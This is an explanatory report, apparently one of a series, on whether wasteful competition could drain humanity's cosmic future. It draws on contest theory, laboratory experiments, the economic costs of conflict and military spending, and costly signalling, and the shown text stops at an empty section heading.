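# Could wasteful competition consume humanity's long-term future?

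## What would it mean for competition to waste the future?

Wasteful competition is spending that improves a party's position relative to its rivals but leaves the group worse off. In an arms race, for example, two neighbouring states that each double their armies end up with the same balance of power and less money for everything else. Economists, biologists and students of war have long studied such behaviour at ordinary scales. Much less has been written about the largest scale, mostly by people interested in the very long run. If civilisation spreads beyond Earth and its parts go on competing, they might waste a large part of what they could otherwise have achieved. Whether that is a serious worry depends partly on how much they could achieve.

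### How much there is to lose

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light sent from Earth today could never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, which is towards the low end of Ord's range. The location of the edge seems fairly secure on the standard model of cosmology, since Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both place it at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far cosmic expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). Telescopes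 can see much further because they collect light that set out long ago. Anyone starting from Earth could affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies now observable.

All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. According to Ord, the picture would stay roughly the same if the density fell slowly as space expanded. If it fell fast enough, the expansion would stop accelerating and the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear. If it rose even slightly, the expansion would tear every galaxy apart in a finite time.

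"Reach" also depends on speed. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation whose ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light gets only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at close to light speed. "Use" is even vaguer. About 98% of matter is dark matter or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be worthless. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. The usable total is therefore uncertain by a large factor. But the question of waste is mostly about shares, so one can reason about losing half of the total without knowing exactly how large it is.

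The endowment also shrinks as space expands, but very slowly. About three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies slip out of reach every year. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. Ord concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch by even one part in 5 billion. A civilisation with no competitors would therefore have almost no reason to rush, but competition might make it rush anyway.

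### Waste and useful rivalry

Plenty of competition benefits people other than the competitors. When two firms compete to make better phones, one may lose its whole investment, but customers still get better phones. A rough test for waste is to imagine every rival cutting its spending by the same proportion. The spending they cut was wasteful if the ranking stays the same and nobody misses what the money bought. If the phones get worse, at least some of it was useful.

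*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) describes a case that comes close to pure waste. Two groups from the same species try to claim the same galaxies. The richer group can send probes of equal mass to every target its rival has chosen, spend its surplus on extra speed, and arrive first everywhere. The poorer group might then give up most of its targets and send fewer, faster probes to the rest, but if the richer group anticipates this, it can do the same. Each round turns more matter into fuel, even though the galaxies are the same whoever reaches them first.

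Even here, some of the fuel is useful. Faster ships can reach more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach, so a civilisation with no rivals would still burn some extra fuel for speed. Only the fuel burned beyond what it would have chosen alone is wasted. The possible size of this excess is studied in models of contests, in which parties spend resources they cannot recover for a better chance at a prize, and in the economist Robin Hanson's work on "burning the cosmic commons", his phrase for using up unowned cosmic resources in a race to claim more of them.

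### Three ways to lose value

Competition can damage the future in three ways. First, a war or a reckless race might kill everyone, leaving no one to use humanity's resources. Second, competition can waste resources year after year while civilisation carries on. Third, the resources that remain may be used poorly, either because the winners have bad values or because competitive pressure has worn away the things worth having. When that loss is permanent and drastic, it is called value erosion.

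A simple product keeps these losses apart:

value obtained = chance of survival × share not spent on competing × value obtained per unit left

Each factor runs from 0 to 1 as long as the future is not actively bad, and 1 means as good as physics and luck allow. Multiplying the factors is only a way of accounting for value and doesn't rest on a theory of behaviour. The most similar published model is in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-term future. That model has two factors, the chance of surviving and the expected value of the future given survival. Splitting the second factor in two separates what rivals waste from what the owners do with the rest.

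Suppose civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving, spends half of its endowment on competing, and gets 80% of the best possible value from each unit it has left. Then the expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, or 36% of the ideal. Here is the same case with different drains:

| Share spent on competing | Value obtained | Loss compared with no drain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | none |
| 3% | 0.698 | 0.022 |
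| 50% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 0.713 |

A 3% drain is small next to the other uncertainties, even though it means losing some 600 million galaxies. After a 99% drain, the future would be worth only about 1% of the ideal, even if the other two factors, safety and values, were perfect. It is easy to show that rivals would waste something, so the important questions are whether some mechanism pushes the share towards the bottom row and whether anything stops it on the way.

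The product also shows how much improving each factor would help. Starting from 0.36, certain survival would raise the total to 0.40, perfect use of what remains would raise it to 0.45, and ending the drain would raise it to 0.72. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) makes the same kind of comparison with two factors, assuming an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk then gains 2% of the best feasible value, while perfecting the surviving future gains 72%, which is 36 times as much. Both sets of inputs are illustrative guesses, and different ones could change the ranking.

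The survival factor in this multiplication has to cover the whole future, and a risk that looks tolerable for one century may be ruinous when it recurs. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing such risks, gives every century the same value and the same chance r of extinction, so the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries. That is four centuries at 20% risk per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%, which is still very little on a cosmic scale. Using a survival factor of 0.9 therefore means assuming that the risk falls almost to zero.

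The factors are also correlated. States that come close to destroying one another are probably wasting a lot on weapons as well. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Averaged over the two cases, a surviving future is worth 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, and the future they have saved is worth only 1.9% in expectation. Similarly, the share of value left after wasteful competition should be estimated for the worlds that survive, and preventing a catastrophe in a conflict-prone world may save little value.

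Finally, using the product means counting twice the resources as worth twice as much. Some people reject that, and on their view most of the table is wrong.

### When is waste an existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or, in the words of *Existential Risk*, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A drain on resources that didn't cause extinction would have to meet the second condition, which depends largely on how much loss counts as "drastic".

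A 99% drain would seem drastic by any ordinary standard, and a 50% drain might also count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions and leans towards one based on the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that "large" might mean 90% but adds that 50% would also be reasonable, which puts a permanent halving exactly at her lower threshold. Forethought's two-factor model is far stricter. It counts a future as near zero only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the best feasible future. A halving is nowhere near that range, and even the 99% drain in the table falls outside it, because the surviving future is still worth 0.8%.

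Competition can cause permanent waste even if it later ends, because burnt fuel cannot be recovered. A civilisation that wastes half its endowment and then makes peace has still lost that half.

A slow drain also fits the definitions badly because they are about events, and a drain may contain no identifiable event. Greaves discusses a dictatorship that is permanent from the start, though only its inner circle knows. She is inclined to date the catastrophe to the takeover, not to the day the public finds out. By the same reasoning, the catastrophe in a wasteful race would occur when the rivals lost their last chance to stop, which might be long before most of the waste. But her measure is a fall in *expected* value. If everybody had always expected the rivals to waste half of everything, no event would cause such a fall, and the loss of ten billion galaxies would never count as a catastrophe,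 which seems to reflect the definition more than the loss itself.

Whether wasteful competition counts as an existential catastrophe matters because some people use that label to set priorities. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. The rule works well if almost all futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls this claim Dichotomy and argues against it. Wasteful competition looks like an obvious problem for Dichotomy, since it could in principle consume any share of the future, from nothing to nearly everything. Defenders of Dichotomy have three possible replies, which differ in how well they work for wasteful competition.

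One possible safeguard is convergence, the idea that any civilisation that gets good enough may keep improving until it is close to the best. For example, rich people with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything left over on it once their own wants are met. Forethought doubts this, partly because some selfish wants are unlimited in aggregate. One person's desire to be the richest alive can be satisfied, but a million people with that desire can never all be satisfied, which is a small-scale example of wasteful competition. Convergence would also come too late to recover whatever is already gone, such as energy lost from stars, even if wise descendants could still reform their institutions.

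A better reply is that value is bounded. If there is a ceiling on how good things can get, and a hundred billion happy people in one solar system would come close to it, then most of the endowment is surplus. Forethought estimates that about 10^22 star systems are accessible. If 99% of them were wasted, 10^20 would remain, which is plenty. Anyone who holds this view can focus on survival instead of worrying about waste. The view has problems, though. It makes the value of an action today depend on how well things went in ancient societies or on alien planets. If the universe already contains a great deal of value elsewhere, humanity's contribution is a small change to the total, and for small changes a bounded scale behaves almost like an unbounded one. The ceiling also doesn't limit how *bad* things could get.

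The remaining reply is that the best uses of resources may be a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses, so only futures devoted to the best uses have much value. Forethought is agnostic about this but points out that Dichotomy would not follow even if it were true. Different groups may divide up space, and if only some of them put their share to the best uses, the total value could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Wasteful competition has the same effect even if every group has perfect values, because if it consumes half the resources, putting the rest to the best uses yields only half the possible value.

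So there is a middle ground, and following Maxipok there can go wrong. Forethought gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. A follower of Maxipok would set it up, which in the terms used above means choosing 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 over 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. With a drain, the mistake could be much larger. In the earlier case worth 0.36, a follower of Maxipok who reserves the word "catastrophe" for losses of 90% or more would work on the extinction risk, where complete success gains 0.04, and ignore the drain, where it gains 0.36.

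## Why do rivals spend resources they would all rather keep?

Two states may keep large armies even though both would be better off with smaller ones, because either would be at a disadvantage if it disarmed alone. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of this kind of situation, which economists still use to study contests from lobbying to war. They can use it to calculate dissipation, the fraction of a prize's value that the contestants together spend competing for it.

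### Tullock's contest

Suppose n parties compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Party i spends x_i, which it never gets back, and its chance of winning is

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive spending is. At r = 0, spending makes no difference and everyone has the same chance of winning. At r = 1, the contest is a raffle, in which somebody who buys 30% of the tickets has a 30% chance. As r grows, the contest approaches an auction in which everybody pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins. One can also read p_i as a share of the prize, which suits prizes that can be divided, such as territory. The mathematics stays the same if the parties care only about their average gain.

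If every party doubles or halves its spending, each party's chance of winning stays the same. By the test for waste in the previous section, everything the parties spend is wasted, as long as nobody else benefits from it.

Party i expects to gain p_i V − x_i. It keeps spending until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly one unit. Writing S for the sum in the denominator, that condition is

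r x_i^(r−1) (S − x_i^r) V / S² = 1

When all the parties spend the same amount x, S equals n x^r, and the condition simplifies to r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1. Therefore

x = rV(n − 1)/n², and total spending = nx = rV(n − 1)/n

This is an equilibrium, because no party can gain by changing its spending if the others keep theirs the same. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* proves that it is the only equilibrium for r up to 1.

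With two rivals and r = 1, each spends a quarter of the prize, so together they spend half of it. Each expects a net gain of a quarter of the prize, compared with half if neither had spent anything. With ten rivals, each spends 9% of the prize, so together they spend 90%. Each then expects a net gain of 1%, compared with 10% if they had drawn lots instead.

Rivals could all gain by agreeing to spend less, but each could then gain more by secretly breaking the agreement. Suppose two rivals who each spend 25 on a prize of 100 agree to cut their spending to 12.5. Each now expects to gain 37.5 instead of 25. But if one secretly raises its spending to 23, its chance of winning rises to 65% and its expected gain to about 42, while the other's expected gain falls to 23. The other rival's best reply is to spend almost 25, and soon both are spending 25 again. An agreement to spend nothing is even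 harder to keep, since anyone who breaks it can win the whole prize by spending a penny.

The formula holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. Above that limit, each party's expected gain, V/n − x, is negative, so it would do better to spend nothing. Tullock applied the formula beyond the limit and concluded that rivals could together spend more than the prize was worth. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries correct this in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*. Above the limit, rivals choose their spending at random so that nobody can predict and narrowly outbid them, and on average their total spending does not exceed the prize. In the extreme case where the higher of two bidders always wins, each picks an amount between zero and V, with every amount equally likely. Their total averages V but exceeds it half of the time. With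 very many bidders, the total exceeds V 44% of the time.

Competition uses up the whole prize on average once r reaches the limit, according to a result in Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), *From Monopoly to Competition*. Here is the share of the prize that the rivals spend in several cases:

| Number of rivals | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 75% | 100% |
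| 10 | 45% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99% | 100% |

So if rivals entered a raffle for everything they could ever own, two rivals would drain 50% of it and a hundred would drain 99%, the figures used as examples in the previous section.

### What makes the waste larger or smaller

Most of the waste comes from the first few rivals. In a raffle, adding a second party wastes half the prize, while going from ten parties to a hundred wastes only another 9%. Each party also spends less as others join, so a crowded contest can waste most of the prize without anyone appearing extravagant. If spending has only a weak effect on who wins, adding rivals can't use up the whole prize. At r = 0.5, even a million rivals would waste only half of it.

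Unequal strength reduces the waste. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) gives the stronger party's chance of winning as ψa/(ψa + (1 − ψ)b), where a and b are the two parties' spending and ψ is the stronger party's advantage from, for example, better technology or geography. Solving this as before shows that each party spends ψ(1 − ψ)V. Together they spend half the prize when they are equally strong (ψ = 0.5) but only 18% of it when ψ = 0.9. The weaker party will probably lose anyway, so it spends little, and the stronger party doesn't need to spend much to beat it.

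Limited budgets also reduce the waste. Two rivals who want a prize of 100 but own only 10 each will spend 20 between them. Nobody alive could spend half of the cosmic endowment, because nobody owns more than a small part of one planet. But the limit loosens if winners can spend their winnings on the next contest.

Free entry increases the waste. Suppose r = 1 and anyone can join by paying a fixed cost F. With n contestants, each expects to gain V/n² before paying F, so newcomers keep joining until V/n² falls to F. If the prize V is 100 and F is 1, there will be ten contestants, who spend 90 on competing and 10 on joining. If F is 25, there will be two, who spend 50 on competing and 50 on joining. In both cases, the contestants' total spending equals the prize. A costly barrier to entry therefore keeps rivals out without saving anything, but a cheap one, such as an enforceable rule about who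 may take part, could save a lot.

Overconfidence draws in still more contestants. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) find that players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome can together spend more than the prize is worth. But when overconfidence is high relative to the number of players, more of it lowers spending.

Rivals who compete repeatedly can avoid the waste altogether. Suppose two rivals compete for a new prize of 100 every year, and each spends nothing as long as the other does the same. Each expects 50 a year. A rival that cheated would gain almost 100 once, but if the other then returned to ordinary competition for good, the cheat could expect only 25 a year afterwards. Holding back is better if a gain next year is worth at least two thirds as much as the same gain today, allowing for both impatience and the chance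 that there will be no next year. With n rivals the threshold is n/(n + 1), or about 91% for ten, so ten rivals need much more patience than two. The arrangement fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. It also fails if a single victory can eliminate the loser, who then can't retaliate.

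So far the rivals have cared only about their own gains. If they care about doing better than one another, they spend more, because every unit spent also lowers the others' chances. *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) shows that each party in a raffle then spends V/n, so their total spending equals the value of the prize even with two rivals. Parties might behave this way without any spite, since evolution in a small population favours doing better than the others, even when this leaves the whole group worse off. Leininger's *Is it really Overdissipation?* finds that this kind of selection can even lead parties to spend more in total than the prize is worth. If long-run competition works more like natural selection than like profit maximisation, the raffle figures in the table are too low.

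### Contests in the laboratory

Economists have tested the raffle version many times by paying volunteers to play it. In the first such experiment, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, participants competed in pairs for $8, with a new opponent each round. The formula predicts a bid of $2, but the average bid was significantly higher. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviews 30 such experiments and finds significant overspending in 28. In the median experiment, people spent 72% more than the formula predicts, and in several experiments they lost money on average.

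Overspending grows with the size of the group. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, participants spent 30% more than predicted in groups of two, 61% more in groups of four and 230% more in groups of nine. The formula predicts that nine players will together spend 89% of the prize, so the groups of nine must have spent nearly three times its value.

Rivals seem to overspend partly by mistake. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, for which the predicted bid is 22.5. People who could spend up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, while those limited to 40 bid 21.0. These averages are close to the 30 and 20 that random bidding would produce. Tight budgets may also explain why two of the 30 experiments found no significant overspending, since participants in one of them could spend at most 20 on a prize of 72.

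People also like winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of participants still paid for a chance to win. Those who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to bid more when money was at stake.

Neither explanation would necessarily hold if players who did badly were removed. Duffy and colleagues tested this with 336 students, who competed in groups of four for shares of a prize of 100. After every round there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one member of the group. In half of the sessions the member who left was chosen at random, and in the other half it was whoever had earned least in the latest round.

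The formula gives a bid of 18.75 for players who maximise their own earnings and 25 for players who maximise their earnings relative to the group. When players were removed at random, the average bid was 27.5, so the four players together spent 110% of the prize. When the lowest earner had to leave, the average was 25.4, or 102% of the prize. The difference between these averages was statistically significant only after the first three removals, when new players had replaced many of the original ones. Removing the lowest earner made players more consistent and eliminated the worst overspending, but the average bid stayed well above 18.75.

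The theory is better at predicting what raises or lowers spending. In a review, Sheremeta (2018) reports that laboratory experiments support most of these predictions, including that unequal rivals compete less fiercely.

Still, the experiments only show what people do once they are in a contest like Tullock's. The experimenters let participants compete for the whole prize, pay small sums, and usually give them no way to make a binding deal. Outside the laboratory, the question is how much of what people own is open to such a contest.

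### What conflict costs in practice

Skaperdas and Vaidya have collected estimates of how much conflict costs real economies. They define conflict as parties choosing costly inputs, such as weapons, lawyers or lobbyists, that work against one another. They call it pure conflict when no third party benefits, which is close to what this report means by wasteful competition.

Blomberg and Hess estimate that conflict cost countries an average of 8% of their consumption over thirty years, and nearly half in many poor countries. In a study of 115 conflicts over the past 75 years, Benmelech and Monteiro find that a country's output falls by a cumulative 13% relative to similar countries in the decade after a conflict begins, and by 20% if it is a civil war. Organised crime can do similar damage. Pinotti estimates that after mafia activity intensified in two regions of southern Italy, output per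 person was 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. By comparison, economists put the loss from the distorting effects of taxes at between 0.5% and 2.5% of output.

These figures overlap and measure different things, so adding them up would be a mistake, and Skaperdas and Vaidya don't give a total. Many of the figures also include destruction and lost investment, which Tullock's model leaves out.

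Conflict can also favor less productive people. In one of Skaperdas and Vaidya's models, two parties with equal resources produce things together but can also make weapons to seize the output. The party whose work adds less to production gives up less by making weapons, so it arms more heavily and takes the larger share. The more productive party would have earned more under secure property rights. Conflict therefore gives people less reason to become productive, and counting weapons would not measure the resulting loss.

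The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that world military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output. The dollar total was a record after eleven years of growth, but the share of output has risen less, from 2.2% in 2016 and 2.4% in 2024. The United States spent 3.1% of its output, China about 1.7% and Russia about 7.5%.

Military spending is an imperfect measure of waste. Official figures omit some related costs, such as intelligence and the long-term care of veterans, and don't cover lobbying, litigation or private security. On the other hand, military research has helped produce civilian technologies such as the internet. Skaperdas and Vaidya reply that a society wanting civilian technology could pay for it directly. Even if the true figure were several times the official one, it would be far below the 50% that a raffle between two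 rivals would produce.

### Why states spend so little on arms

The main reason is probably that states can't easily take most of what other states own. Skaperdas and Vaidya have a model that makes this precise. Two parties have a total income of Y, of which a share σ is secure, thanks to law, international agreements or anything else that protects it. They arm, and then either fight over the rest or divide it peacefully. In a peaceful division, arms have a weight of β and an equal split has a weight of 1 − β. Each party then spends

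β(1 − σ)Y/4

With no security and full weight on arms, each rival spends a quarter of total income, just as in Tullock's raffle. For their combined spending to fall to 2.5% of income, β(1 − σ) has to be 0.05. Either 5% of income could be insecure and divided strictly according to strength, or 10% could be insecure with arms counting for half. This calculation treats the world as two equal blocs and works backwards from the spending figure, so it can't confirm the model. But it gives a sense of how peaceful the world must be, on this view, for states to arm as little as they do.

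There is better evidence that rivals spend and fight more when there is more to seize. Dube and Vargas estimate that the 137% rise in the price of oil between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality in Colombia. According to Lei and Michaels, the discovery of a giant oilfield raises a country's chance of internal armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points within four to eight years, from a baseline of about 10%. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite both findings.

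A state may spend far more when its survival is at stake. Ukraine's military spending rose from 3.7% of output in 2016 to about 40% in 2025. In the two-party model with nothing secure, equal parties would each spend half their income. Ukraine and Russia are not equal, and the war has shrunk Ukraine's economy, which raises the percentage. Even so, this simplest model looks much less absurd for a country fighting for survival than for the world in an average year.

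Norms, as well as security, affect how much rivals arm. If everybody expects disputed income to be split evenly whatever the balance of arms, β is zero and nobody gains by arming. Whether such a norm can last depends on how destructive war is. In the model, peace can hold even if neither side has weapons, provided a fight would destroy at least half of the disputed income. If a fight would destroy only 10%, each side would gain by attacking an unarmed neighbour, so peace requires β to be at least 0.4. Rivals could therefore be forced to spend more on arms in peacetime when war would be less destructive. The model leaves out other causes of war, such as secrets and promises that nobody can enforce.

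Some poor societies may have spent little on arms because their rulers couldn't raise the money, rather than because they preferred peace. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that pre-modern states typically spent less than 5% of output on everything, including war. They also argue that modern states, which can raise far more, have mostly moved their internal conflicts from the battlefield to courts and parliaments. If so, a rich civilisation could fund much larger contests but may also have better ways to prevent them.

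### Does the 2.5% carry over to the far future?

If rivals spread through space and always spent 2.5% of everything on arms, they would lose the equivalent of about 500 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. That is close to the 3% drain in the previous section, which barely changed the value of the future. The world's military budgets show that rivals without a common government needn't waste half of what they have. Anyone who expects the far future to follow Tullock's raffle has to explain why it would be so much more wasteful than the present.

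Rivals may spend these resources because galaxies start out with no owner. Most of today's output comes from people working together under laws, and an invader would have trouble seizing that arrangement intact. Unclaimed matter and energy are more like oil, because whoever controls the place gets most of the value. In the model's terms, σ might begin near zero, and there might be no established norm for dividing things up. But σ could rise quickly if settled territory turned out to be easy to defend. The wasteful phase might then be a short race to claim galaxies, like the one between two groups described earlier, rather than a permanent arms race.

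Rivals might also spend heavily because the outcome could be permanent. States today compete over income that will keep coming whoever wins this year's dispute, and they expect to face the same neighbours next year. If one contest settled who owned a galaxy forever, the prize would be everything that galaxy could ever produce, and the losers would have no later chance to retaliate. Both differences would push spending up towards the limit of the rivals' resources.

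Even if humanity wasted all of its output for the next thousand years, it would directly lose only a negligible part of the cosmic endowment, because nearly all of those resources are out of reach for now. Competitive spending could directly consume a large share of the future only if the rivals were spending the resources of galaxies. A present-day arms race could do comparable damage only indirectly, by causing a catastrophe or by determining who competes later and under what rules.

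## When is costly signalling wasteful, and would it last?

Rivals also spend resources to convince others of qualities that nobody can see directly, such as talent, wealth or strength. Any job applicant can claim to be talented, so an employer has little reason to believe the claim. A costly signal is a display that people believe because faking it would demand too much of the sender. It works only if some senders find it easier than others do, or gain more from it. If a diploma took everyone the same effort and brought everyone the same reward, either everybody would get one or nobody would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

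Unlike the spending in Tullock's contest, a signal may give somebody useful information. Whether the signal is wasteful depends on how valuable that information is and whether there was a way to get it with fewer resources.

### Spence's model of schooling

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes a job market in which schooling teaches nothing useful. Half of the workers produce 1 unit each and the other half produce 2, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Counting money, time and effort, y units of schooling cost a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2. If nobody gets any schooling, the employer pays everyone the average output, 1.5.

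Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least y\* units of schooling produce 2 and that all others produce 1, and pays them accordingly. Workers will get either exactly y\* or no schooling, since any other amount costs more without raising their pay. The less able get no schooling if 1 > 2 − y\*, and the more able get y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y\* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that every worker with schooling produces 2 and every worker without it produces 1, which confirms the belief.

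Here is what workers have left after paying for their schooling, and what share of total output the schooling uses up:

| Schooling | Abler workers keep | Less able workers keep | Share of output spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets any | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Abler workers get 1.1 | 1.45 | 1 | 18% |
| Abler workers get 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 25% |
| Abler workers get 1.9 | 1.05 | 1 | 32% |
| Everyone gets 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 20% |

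Every worker would prefer the first row. But an abler worker who dropped out alone would earn only 1, so she stays in school. Raising y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 makes schooling cost more without helping the employer sort workers any better. In the last row, the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of schooling and 1 to anyone without. Everyone gets the schooling because anyone who skipped it would be worse off, so the employer learns nothing from it.

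Signalling does benefit able workers when they are rare. If only a fifth of workers are able, the employer pays everyone 1.2 when no one signals. With signalling and y\* at 1.1, the able keep 1.45 and the rest keep 1. The average falls from 1.2 to 1.09 because schooling moves income between workers without adding to it.

Spence accepts that the schooling may not all be waste, because outside the model an employer who knows who is able can put people in the right jobs, which may raise output. In the cheapest case in the table, better job matching would have to raise output by 18% to cover the cost of the schooling. Even then, the schooling would be partly wasteful if a cheaper test could sort people equally well.

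The waste also depends on how much harder the signal is to fake than to send honestly. If schooling cost abler workers a hundredth of what it cost less able workers, instead of half, y\* could be anywhere from just above 1, where each abler worker would spend about 0.01 on schooling, to nearly 100, where each would spend almost their whole gain in pay. Competition between employers might push y\* down, because an employer that asked for slightly less schooling could attract abler workers at a slightly lower wage.

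### The handicap principle

Biologists have a similar puzzle about animals. Peahens prefer peacocks with large tails, and a weak male would gain from growing one, so it is unclear why a large tail should be a reliable sign of quality. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that the tail is reliable because it is a handicap that only a strong male can survive. He went on to argue for a general handicap principle, according to which signals must be costly to be reliable and animals prove their quality by wasting resources.

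In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) trace how this idea became widely accepted and argue that it is wrong. Early mathematical models did not support it, partly because a female who chooses a burdened male has burdened sons. Richard Dawkins objected that, by the same logic, natural selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi added a more plausible hypothesis, that males adjust their displays to their own condition.

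In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen published a model in which each male chooses how much to advertise, and the same increase in advertising reduces a weak male's survival more than a strong male's. Strong males therefore advertise more, and females can judge a male's quality from his display. The model closely resembles Spence's, with survival in place of money and effort. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that honest signals require waste, and most biologists came to agree.

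Penn and Számadó reply that Grafen's equations only describe the added cost of advertising slightly more, not the total cost. Grafen gets a positive total by also assuming that the weakest male has no advertising cost. If each increase in advertising from there adds a cost, every better male must bear some cost. Without that assumption, honest advertising could cost nothing or even benefit the male directly. Honesty also doesn't always require cheating to cost some senders more than others. A hungry chick gains more from a worm than a full one does, so begging can be honest even if it costs both chicks the same.

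Penn and Számadó also object to calling displays wasteful, since a peacock whose tail wins him enough mates has made a good investment. That is a fair criticism of Zahavi, but it doesn't show that peacocks as a group are better off. In Spence's model, too, schooling is a good investment for each abler worker but leaves them worse off as a group. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz complained that male Argus pheasants would never agree to stop competing to grow the largest wing feathers. Natural selection doesn't act for the good of the species, so this isn't an objection to Darwin, but the pheasants might still be better off if they all had smaller feathers.

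### Only cheating has to be expensive

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) uses a toy model to show that honest signals can be costless. An animal can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal therefore advertises its true quality. Milder penalties also keep signals honest, provided the cost rises steeply just above the honest level.

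Male sparrows have black bibs that seem to take almost no resources to grow, yet roughly signal strength. Birds with larger bibs seem more likely to win fights, and other birds seem to attack those whose bibs exaggerate their strength. The sparrows' advantage over peacocks is that rivals can check the signal by starting a fight, whereas a peahen can't find out about a male's genes until long after she has chosen him.

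People often keep one another honest in the same way. If a dealer sells you a car after exaggerating its fuel economy, you may sue him or ruin his reputation. You probably won't punish him for making the car sound worse than it is. He can therefore tell the truth without penalty, and risks punishment only for lies that would help him.

Cost-free signals can also be better for everyone. In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann find honest, cost-free signals in a standard model of begging between relatives that leave all participants better off than the costly signals in earlier work. In the model in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, honest signals can even benefit the sender before anyone responds.

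So rivals who need to communicate honestly don't necessarily have to use up large amounts of resources. Anyone who predicts that they will has to explain why they couldn't punish liars instead. One good explanation is that the signal is unavoidably risky, as when a chick's begging cries attract predators regardless of how hungry it is. Punishment can also harm honest signallers, because sparrows that misread a bib may attack an honest bird. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals mainly when they will deal with each other only once, when nobody can check the claim, or when they would gain more by lying than any likely punishment would take away.

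### What happens when a signal becomes easy to fake

A costly signal stops working if somebody finds an easy way to fake it. This recently happened to written job applications, since language models can now write a tailored cover letter in seconds. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short proposal and a price, which ranged from $30 to $250 in their sample. Before language models, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better to the job raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Better proposals took more effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models arrived, a tailored proposal no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

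Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals and everything else stayed the same. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Yet the total gain to workers and employers together would fall by only 1%, partly because workers would no longer spend time writing. The proposals therefore strongly affected who got hired but added very little overall. This is still much better than in Spence's example, where schooling is a pure loss.

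*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the platform gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead of demanding another costly signal. Using work histories as a signal wastes little effort, because the work was worth doing anyway. But they may be a poor replacement for cover letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

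### Could auditing replace display?

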